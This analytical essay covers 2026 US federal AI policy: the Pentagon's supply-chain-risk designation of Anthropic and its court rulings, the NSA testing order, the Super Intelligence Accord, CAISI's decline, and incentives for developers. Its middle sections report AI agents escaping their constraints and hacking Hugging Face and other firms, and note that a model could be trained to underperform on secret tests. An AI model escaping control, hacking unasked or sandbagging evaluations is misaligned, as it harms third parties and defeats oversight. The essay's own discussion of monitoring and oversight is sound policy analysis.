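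Congress passed what is now 10 U.S.C. 3252 in 2010 because it feared that a globalised electronics industry would leave Pentagon systems open to attack. It passed 41 U.S.C. 4713 in 2018 as part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Both laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier without the usual procedure for barring a contractor, and their definitions of a supply chain risk seem similar at first glance.

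| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" the system | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
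| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |

"Adversary" and "subvert" suggest an enemy acting in secret. "Any person" and "manipulate" more easily fit a company that openly builds its own preferences into its product. But in § 4713 "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and judges often interpret a general word in light of the specific ones before it. The judges in Washington disagreed on that point.

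### Judge Lin's finding of retaliation

Lin provisionally blocked all the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on every claim but one, though she excused some agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out Trump's order.

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway.

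Lin found the motive in the officials' statements. Michael wrote in his assessment that the company's risk level had risen partly because it was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric". The timing also supported this finding, since nobody had recorded a concern about supply chain risk during two years of the same restrictions, and the orders came the day after Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms.

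The government replied that it would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused without saying anything publicly. Lin found that this conflicted with another claim by the government's lawyers, that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. If so, signing would not have made the company safe, and its refusal to sign could not explain the designation.

The government's technical case had also narrowed. Michael first warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic answered with undisputed evidence that a deployed model is static, that the company cannot reach it or switch it off, and that a new version must pass tests by the Pentagon and its cloud providers before anyone uses it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a later version. Lin pointed out that many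 software suppliers could try to hide something in an update. Anthropic differed only in that it had asked questions and explained its refusal in public.

The judge also held that § 3252 covers covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had skipped other steps that the law requires. He asserted that no less intrusive measure would work, but nothing in the record shows that anyone considered one. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from the man negotiating the contract. The government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before labelling it a danger. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors' private dealings with the company.

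*Umbehr*, the Supreme Court's decision about the Kansas trash hauler, lets courts weigh a contractor's speech against the government's needs as a customer. Lin held that this more lenient test did not apply, because a customer cannot stop other companies from trading with a supplier. She added that the government would have lost under that test anyway.

Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. She also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not done enough to prove it.

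### The D.C. Circuit's answer

The three judges in Washington had been less receptive to Anthropic from the start. On 8 April they refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports.

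On 25 September, Judges Katsas and Rao, both nominated by Trump, upheld the designation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, nominated by George H. W. Bush, dissented.

Katsas based his opinion on Anthropic's control over how Claude is made. The company admits that it trains restrictions into the model to prevent certain tasks. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to decline national security work that the Pentagon considered necessary and covered by the contract (quoted in ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label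 Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He called the prospect of over-restricted models shutting down during an operation "deeply sobering".

The majority read the definition in § 4713 as not requiring hostile intent. According to CCIA's summary, they took "manipulate" to mean only to arrange, operate or control something skilfully, and "deny" to mean to decline to grant or allow. On this reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse a task does both. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the statute depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Because they did not need to find a bad motive, the judges could say that they had "no quarrel" with the San Francisco ruling.

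Katsas's argument is better than Michael's first one, because Anthropic does decide what each new Claude will refuse. But the history gives it limited support. According to Lin, the CDC's refusals came from the commercial model, not Claude Gov. The question about the overseas operation came from an Anthropic executive who took no further action, and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. The two disputed limits were in the contract, not the software. If a model refused ordinary military tasks, the Pentagon's own tests would probably reveal it before anyone relied on the model in combat, but a rarer refusal in a situation nobody had thought to test would be harder to catch.

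The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a term the department considered essential, and not because the company supports more regulation of AI. This only partly answers Lin's finding. She had asked whether officials punished Anthropic for publicly criticising the Pentagon's terms, which is different from lobbying for AI laws. The refusal and the criticism could both have been motives, and Michael's assessment cites both the restrictive terms and the hostile publicity. It is harder to tell whether the Pentagon would have issued the designation if Anthropic had kept quiet, but its actions before the dispute became public suggest that it would have kept negotiating.

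CCIA quotes Henderson as arguing that Congress wrote § 4713 for "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor that will enforce restrictions the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. Her objection also applies to other software, because licences routinely limit what a customer may do and some products enforce those limits automatically, for example by not running on more computers than the customer has paid for.

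Under the two rulings, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Lin's decision still blocks Trump's ban across the rest of the government and Hegseth's order against all commercial dealings with the company.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

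### The billions Anthropic says it could lose

Anthropic told Lin in a declaration that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected to the Pentagon by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars". These figures assume that the designation and the business restrictions all take effect. They also depend on a guess about how many customers would leave, and the wide percentage range shows how rough that guess was.

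More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the measures. One partner, with a contract worth several million dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which was unrelated to defence. Trade associations for government contractors told the court that some of their members had had contracts terminated and partnerships frozen.

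The government offered no competing estimate in the evidence Lin describes. It pointed to news reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave the reports little weight because her injunction had been in force since March, so they could not show what would have happened without it.

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company claimed to have already lost billions in business. Its claim in Lin's court was conditional, which is easier to believe because the broadest measures were in effect for only four weeks. The September ruling makes the worst case even less likely, because contractors may keep using Claude for civilian work. Some may still drop it entirely if that is simpler than keeping it out of their military projects.

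The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, which Anthropic could have given up without much harm. Most of the loss it feared would have come from other companies taking their business elsewhere to stay on good terms with the government. This risk mattered because Anthropic was preparing to go public.

### What the Pentagon got from OpenAI

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. Hegseth's January instruction applied to every AI contract, so OpenAI presumably agreed to allow any lawful use. The agreement also included some kind of "safety layer". Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in the leaked memo where he blamed politics for Anthropic's treatment. But he was writing about a rival that had just taken his customer, so his word alone is not a reason to think the layer useless.

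It is odd that Anthropic's contractual limits led to a designation and OpenAI's technical layer did not, since a filter, unlike a contract, can block a request. If that layer can block requests, it fits Katsas's definition of manipulation at least as well as Anthropic's limits do. The obvious difference is that the Pentagon had agreed to OpenAI's layer.

Some employees of other vendors shared Anthropic's concerns, although Hegseth claimed that the vendors themselves had never raised them. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. In San Francisco, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage open debate among the people who best understand how AI could go wrong.

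### Censorship, or control of a military tool?

Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic with words from the previous year's debate, such as "woke" and "ideological", but neither of the disputed limits affected what Claude would tell anyone about race, history or politics. Preventing soldiers from using Claude to run an autonomous weapon did not keep them from hearing an opinion, so if anyone's speech was at stake, it was Anthropic's.

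Many of the company's supporters saw the case that way, including groups that usually favour Republican economic policy. TPAF (2026), the foundation of a free-market taxpayers' group, argued that the government was attaching unconstitutional conditions to doing business with it and would destabilise markets. Metz, in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, reports the company's claim that the principle affects every federal contractor whose views the government dislikes. When Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, he would not answer yes or no.

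The other reading is that the dispute was about who controls the military's use of the technology. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". His organisation, the America First Policy Institute, backs the administration, and he filed a brief for the Pentagon.

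If a swarm of drones attacked a warship faster than its crew could approve each shot, the captain would want software that fires by itself. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, the arrangement would be useless to the captain. The accountability argument for GSA's ban on refusals also applies here, even if Anthropic's limits were wise, because voters can remove a president who misuses weapons but cannot remove Amodei.

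Anthropic has two replies. The first is that suppliers often state what their products cannot safely do, and a manufacturer can rate an engine part for a certain temperature without claiming a veto over the air force. Amodei presented the limit on autonomous weapons this way, as a judgment about how Claude fails. This reply fits the surveillance limit less well, because a model may be quite good at surveillance, and Anthropic told the court that abandoning its limits would also contradict its "deeply held values". The better reply for surveillance is that Congress has not yet decided how the government may use AI on Americans' records. Until it does, "any lawful use" mostly leaves the decision to the officials who want to use the tool.

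The argument about command explains why the negotiations failed, and it would have justified ending the contract, which Lin agreed the Pentagon could do and Amodei had offered to help with. But the argument does not explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why a contractor could not use it for non-military work. Retaliation better explains those measures. The exclusion under § 4713 is the hardest to classify because it covers only Pentagon work but rests on the same signature and four days of paperwork as the other measures.

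Katsas's reasoning could matter to developers that have no dispute with the Pentagon over weapons or surveillance. He relied on Claude being trained to decline some tasks, which is also true of any model trained to refuse advice on making viruses more contagious. If an Army laboratory wanted that advice for vaccine research, the developer's good intentions would be no defence under § 4713. Developers would be safer settling such refusals with the Pentagon in advance.

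## Why did the administration seek safety testing in 2026?

In April 2026, a month after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the company announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The most advanced models had become good at finding flaws in important software that people had overlooked for years. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos at first only to selected partners, so that they could strengthen their defences before the technology spread, as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* recounts. On 2 June, Trump, who had revoked Biden's order on AI sixteen months earlier, signed an order inviting developers to let the government examine their most powerful models before release.

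### Mythos and the June order

Nearly every large program contains mistakes its makers have not noticed, and some of these let an outsider break in. A person who finds one can tell the maker, who then repairs it, or keep quiet and exploit it. Finding such mistakes used to take scarce skill and a lot of time, which limited the number of serious attacks. A model that finds them quickly helps both attackers and defenders, so it matters a great deal who gets it first.

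The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) wrote in a one-page summary of the order that models can find unknown vulnerabilities by themselves, "generate working exploits" and carry out complex cyber operations with little human input. This kind of danger suited an administration that distrusted talk of AI safety. Lutnick had told CAISI in 2025 to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and an engineer can check whether a flaw that a model reports is real. The danger is also politically neutral, and it threatened the government's own computers.

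Mythos probably best explains the timing of the order. In *New AI Executive Order*, a law firm's note to clients, Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) write that the order followed reports about what the newest models could do to software. Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck, a software security company, told CPO Magazine that Mythos "accelerated the administration's return to pre-release model scrutiny". He called it a return because CAISI already had voluntary testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

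In late May, the White House called off a signing ceremony for the executive order at the last minute, when technology executives had already gathered for it. Trump said he didn't want the federal government to slow down innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, points out that the order he signed less than two weeks later was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May, so he was not persuaded by a substantial rewrite.

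### What a developer is asked to do

Suppose a developer has nearly finished a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), it can ask the government whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government systems, decides with the help of classified cyber tests. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The developer and the government can then choose those partners together. Trump also said in the order that defensive tools should reach rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which have valuable systems and few security staff.

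The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. But the government cannot extend the period or forbid a release. Trump wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order does not use the words "safety", "bias" or "censorship", or mention biological or chemical weapons.

Trump did not name CAISI either. He told the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cyber agency to design the tests and to consult Commerce through the head of NIST. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the new assessments may build on CAISI's existing ones, which also cover biological and chemical weapons.

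Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues that the order is voluntary in form but has mandatory implications. A developer that skips the tests breaks no law, but a bank might refuse to buy a model the government has not examined, and an insurer might charge the bank more for using it. A commentator in CPO Magazine similarly wrote that NIST's voluntary standards "gain teeth" once customers, insurers and auditors begin to expect them. This pressure works only if customers can find out which developers took part in the tests.

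### A framework that nobody published

The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers", and they met the 1 August deadline. On 4 August, the White House briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that day that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details, even though officials were supposed to design the framework with developers. Semafor expected it to resemble the evaluations already under way.

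*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The White House had still not published the document on 10 September, when CBS News reported that neither the administration nor the companies had to release a review's results or even confirm that it took place. The public's information came from developers. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its new Astra model, and he called the process "productive".

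The NSA has good reasons to keep its tests secret. If it published the problems, a developer could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid being covered, and attackers could learn which weaknesses the agency worries about. Those reasons don't apply to the rules for taking part, such as how officials will protect a model they have borrowed and who will see the results. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. Tim Harper, who works there, said the public "has a right to know" how the government interprets the law.

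Secrecy also favours the largest companies. Semafor noted that developers the White House did not brief would face a complicated choice about whether to opt in, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller AI labs were unhappy. In Paris, Vance had promised to protect start-ups from rules that suit incumbents. Sacks had called California's SB 53 an example of regulatory capture, but every company could read its duties under that law.

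### The breaches of July

In July, OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped their constraints and broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. It was the first of several such incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026). Anthropic also reported that its agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

These events cannot have caused the June order, which had already set the August deadline, but they did change the problem. With Mythos, officials worried that a criminal or a foreign government would use a powerful model to attack American systems. At Hugging Face, the intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and nobody outside the company had to misuse them. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the August framework tests hacking capabilities. Such a test can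 show that a model is able to break into a company's servers, but it is much less informative about whether the model will do so unasked.

The breaches also made inaction politically riskier. Midterm elections were due in November, and voters were increasingly pressing lawmakers to slow or curb AI. In CBS polling, nearly two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would probably not ensure that AI was used appropriately. Several executives at the leading developers had also begun to call for a slower pace.

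### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Amodei's signature is the most surprising, because Trump had called Anthropic "radical left" and "woke" in February and a federal court had upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company four days before the ceremony.

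The companies promised four layers of control. If an agent under test starts probing a third party's server, the company's monitoring should detect and stop it. An internal team should already have checked that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should have checked it again. An independent board committee receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

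The first layer covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Companies also promised controls to keep their models from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways", and agreed to monitor their models' "alignment", or how closely a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions. Lutnick had left loss of human control out of CAISI's mandate in 2025. The Accord brought it back after the July breaches had demonstrated at least one form of it.

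| | Biden's reporting duty, 2023 | Order of June 2026 | Accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Mandatory until Trump revoked it | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or fewer for biological models | Those the NSA's director designates for their cyber capabilities | Those of the six signatories |
| Dangers | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; models that hack unasked |
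| Who tests | The developer | The government | The developer, then an outside auditor or evaluator |
| Who receives the results | The Commerce Department | The government, which may share them with developers and researchers | The company's board |

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the Accord as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor and give it an easy task. The signatories will also meet regularly to set their own standards and best practices, which raises a concern about regulatory capture. More than a month after the signing, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

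The promises may still have some value. Outside auditors and board committees create records, and managers find it harder to ignore a written warning that has reached their directors. Consumer law might also apply, as it can to a developer's published framework, although much of the Accord's wording is too general to enforce easily. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

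On the same day, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition of the term within 60 days. The order applied to NIST, which had told its research partners to drop the term "AI safety" in 2025. NIST's web page introducing its work in the field, *Super intelligence* (2017), is marked as modified on 30 September 2026.

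### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the ceremony, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer who once headed the Securities and Exchange Commission, and he has no background in the technology industry. Trump also named three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, head of the personnel office; and Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Amodei for the Pentagon and then written the risk assessment of Anthropic. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to the list.

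The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's proper role, so the report is due in early 2027. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the Force's charter directs it to review how the government learns about breaches, hacks and other incidents. That would be useful, since the public first heard of several of the summer's incidents from the companies involved. The Force will also look for ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities", which means making better use of current powers before seeking new ones.

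Clayton mainly argues that the United States must lead. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, because coming second would increase the risks from adversaries and coming first would make them easier to address. This makes sense for Mythos, because an American company found out what such a model could do, and American banks and utilities had a chance to repair their software before a hostile government had the same tool. The argument is weaker for the July breaches, because the danger came from an American developer that was already ahead, and a bigger lead would not have protected Hugging Face.

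Clayton has also rejected a pause in development, arguing that other countries would continue. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) quotes him as saying that no American should think a pause "a good strategy". That is a reasonable objection to a pause by one country, but testing a model for 30 days is a much shorter delay, and the administration had already accepted it.

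Trump remained hostile to regulation throughout. He repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax" and blamed "negative forces" for them, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. He argued that a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage and that federal law enforcement could deal with people who misuse the technology. In the June order, he told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into a computer. Prosecution may deter a criminal who uses AI to attack a hospital, but it is harder to apply to agents that break in on their own, because the main federal hacking law mostly punishes people who act knowingly or intentionally.

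### CAISI's year

While the White House was building new arrangements, the administration hired Collin Burns in April to direct CAISI, the government's existing testing body, and dismissed him within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic. The government was fighting Anthropic in two courts at the time. A developer's former employee might need to stand aside when CAISI tests that developer's models, but few people have experience testing the most advanced models, and many of them gained it at a handful of companies.

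His successor, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months, just before the framework was due. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of CAISI.

CAISI then stopped publishing reports on how safely certain systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its predecessor, AISI, had the same budget in 2024. OpenAI was among those asking policymakers to give the centre more money.

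By October, it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Citing unnamed officials, CNA reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CNA also reported that Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with Commerce. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

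Critics of the move fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to do the testing. Suppose CAISSI finds that an American model helps novices make a pathogen, a week before a launch that the president has praised. Testers at Commerce could send that finding to the developer and perhaps publish a summary later, but testers who answer to the White House must first give it to people whose stated aim is for American companies to win. CAISI already had a similar conflict, but it still published scores that sometimes favoured Chinese models.

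Supporters reply that closeness to the White House would give the centre more prominence, and perhaps more funding. CAISSI depends on companies' cooperation, and they are more likely to respond to the White House than to a small unit of a standards agency. Its findings are also useless if nobody acts on them. If testers discover that a new model can break into a widely used hospital system, Cairncross can help organise repairs across the government in a way Raman cannot.

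The short record so far favours the critics. Kratsios and Cairncross may have helped to manage the centre since about April, but it has still lost a second director and stopped issuing public reports, and its budget had not grown by November. Federal budgets usually change once a year, so more money could still come. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had planned to rename AISI, wants Congress to make the centre a permanent part of NIST. A statute could let its staff brief the White House and require them to publish their methods and results, with dangerous details removed.

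### What became of the charge of censorship?

The administration continued to make the charge of censorship about what models say on politics. On 17 June, 15 days after Trump signed the testing order, GSA published the draft clause that would require vendors to "ensure" their models are neutral. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), published that month, listed "defending free speech" among the aims of the legislative framework that Trump had unveiled in March. The order against "woke AI" did not depend on the new testing policy, so a company that submitted its model to the NSA could still have to defend it against a complaint of political bias.

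The administration came to treat severe AI risks as a national security matter. Clayton called the technology a "national security issue" in September. Lutnick had complained in June 2025 that national security was a cover for censorship, but a year later the president cited national security to justify classified tests of American models. The White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* presents the administration's record as a single policy running "from clearing barriers in January 2025 to frontier security in 2026".

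David Sacks's position changed more than the official documents did. In October 2025, he accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. By September 2026, he had left his post as AI czar and was backing much of what Altman and Amodei said about the danger, as well as the idea of a slowdown. But he still rejected the suggestion that a government should make the companies act, telling them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. Sacks co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Trump has commissioned to write a report on AI's risks.

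The 2026 arrangements are open to an objection that House Republicans had raised about the Biden administration's dealings with social media companies. They argued that officials can influence companies through private contacts, without a law that anyone can read or challenge. In August 2026, White House officials privately briefed a small group of developers on a framework they would not publish, for reviews whose results nobody has to disclose. There is no evidence that anyone used these meetings to influence what a chatbot says about politics, and the framework reportedly concerns hacking. But if an official asked a developer to change a political answer during such a review, outsiders would have no obvious way to find out.

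## How large were the rewards and penalties for developers?

A developer that receives a complaint from Washington, whether on X or in a private briefing, has to decide whether it would gain more than it would lose by giving in. The same comparison applies whether the company is considering loosening a filter on advice about viruses, rewriting its guidelines on politics, accepting a military contract without its usual limits, or staying silent on a bill it would otherwise support.

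A company that gives way to federal pressure may be more likely to win federal business and less likely to face an official penalty. It may also save money, since safeguards take staff and refusals annoy customers. But it may lose customers and employees who trusted it to behave differently, and it may face lawsuits or fines. Its model may also do harm that a stronger safeguard would have prevented.

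Let B be the value of the federal business and q the increase in the chance of getting it. Let P be the size of the penalty and r the reduction in the chance of suffering it. S is the money saved. T, L and H are the expected losses from lost trust, legal exposure and harm. Giving way pays if:

qB + rP + S > T + L + H

For a company that counts only its own losses, H is much too small, because people outside the company would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe.

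The terms q and r are easy to overlook. A large contract gives a developer no reason to drop a weapons filter if officials would sign even with the filter in place.

### What each federal channel rewarded

Federal officials could help or hurt a developer through six main channels, and these rewarded different behaviour.

| Channel | Weaker severe-risk safeguards | Fewer political refusals | Wider military use | Silence |
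|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contracts | No | Somewhat, at civilian agencies | Yes, from January 2026 | No clear effect |
| Low-price government-wide deals | No | Somewhat, through neutrality terms | No | Only during Trump's ban on Anthropic |
| Exclusion from defence supply chains | Not so far | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chip exports and data-centre permits | No | No | No | Possibly |
| Relief from state law | Indirectly | No | No | Slightly |
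| Public praise or attack | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed $200 million contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Washington Technology's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year* (2025). Anthropic prohibited mass surveillance of Americans, and xAI's Grok had praised Hitler that same month, yet both companies got contracts, so the awards gave developers little reason to strengthen or weaken their safeguards. In January 2026 Hegseth required "any lawful use" in every AI contract, and developers that limited military use then risked losing contracts. He did not ask developers to let their public products give advice on nerve agents. At civilian agencies, the order against "woke AI" rewarded even-handed answers, which a developer could provide by refusing less or by refusing both sides equally.

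The government-wide deals, which GSA calls OneGov, at first earned developers almost nothing. OpenAI charged agencies $1 a year, and xAI charged $0.42 per organisation (GSA, 2025). The companies presumably hoped that officials who got used to a chatbot would later pay for it. GSA estimates that its AI agreements have saved the government about $1.4 billion, so on paper the developers gave up a lot of revenue to win government customers.

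By late 2026 some developers were starting to charge more than nominal prices. GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list updated on 25 November, shows OpenAI offering half off the price of tokens, the small units of text by which developers bill for usage, until December 2028. Anthropic offers 40 per cent off until January 2029, while Google, xAI and Perplexity still charge less than 50 cents per agency. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's offer, announced on 27 October, followed an earlier deal that GSA had already extended.

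Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) estimates that the discount will save the government $1 billion. At 40 per cent off, the government would pay $1.5 billion for purchases with a list price of $2.5 billion. If the estimate covers the whole term of about 27 months, spending would be nearly $700 million a year, several times the average annual value of the Pentagon contract. The estimate depends on a forecast of usage, because agencies have no minimum to spend. But about 500 federal, state and local organisations already use Claude, and usage at federal civilian agencies has grown about 20-fold in a year.

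Anthropic got this business while the Pentagon still excluded it, and without giving up its two disputed limits. Trump's ban had shut the company out of the civilian market for a few weeks, until Judge Lin blocked the ban. Without her ruling, exclusion from that market would have punished Anthropic much more than losing the Pentagon contract.

Excluding a company from defence supply chains also affects its customers. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that contractors relying on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption unless Anthropic wins its challenge. Steptoe, another law firm, expects the Pentagon to press harder on contractors it has already told to remove Claude (*D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). A contractor choosing between two similar models therefore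 has good reason to pick the one whose developer has never been in a dispute with Hegseth.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon will also use this power to punish developers for severe-risk safeguards. In October, 17 former national security officials asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their argument that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". The best-known signatories served Democratic presidents, but their worry follows from the court's reasoning, which required no bad motive. So far, the Pentagon has used the power against a leading American developer only in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

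Policy on chip exports and data-centre permits had little to do with safeguards. On the day he signed the order against "woke AI", Trump signed another to speed up federal permits for large data centres, regardless of what the owner's models refuse to do. Export policy mainly rewards companies that sell chips. A model developer may gain from tighter controls because they slow its Chinese competitors, and Nolan reports that Amodei publicly urged stricter ones. However, a developer that wants to build data centres abroad may need an export licence for the chips, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the officials who grant licences.

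Relief from state law, by contrast, would go to every developer, including those that had lobbied against the relief, so no company could earn a larger share by loosening a filter. If the federal government overrode a law such as California's SB 53, large developers would no longer have a state duty to publish a safety framework and follow it. In the comparison above, this would reduce L, the legal cost of weakening a safeguard, without adding any reward for doing so. A company that wanted the relief also had a small reason not to campaign for state laws the way Anthropic had.

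A public attack can also lower a company's value. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). If an attack lowered that valuation by 1 per cent, shareholders would lose $3.8 billion on paper, or 19 times the Pentagon contract's ceiling. Officials publicly attacked developers over image generators that got history wrong, support for state laws and limits on military use. They did not use such attacks to demand that a chatbot give more help with pathogens.

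### A small contract and a large threat

Anthropic's annualized revenue was roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025. The table compares that figure with what the company stood to gain or lose.

| Amount | Share of a $9 billion run rate |
|---|---|
| Pentagon contract at its ceiling, spread over two years: $100 million a year | 1% |
| The same ceiling, paid in a single year: $200 million | 2% |
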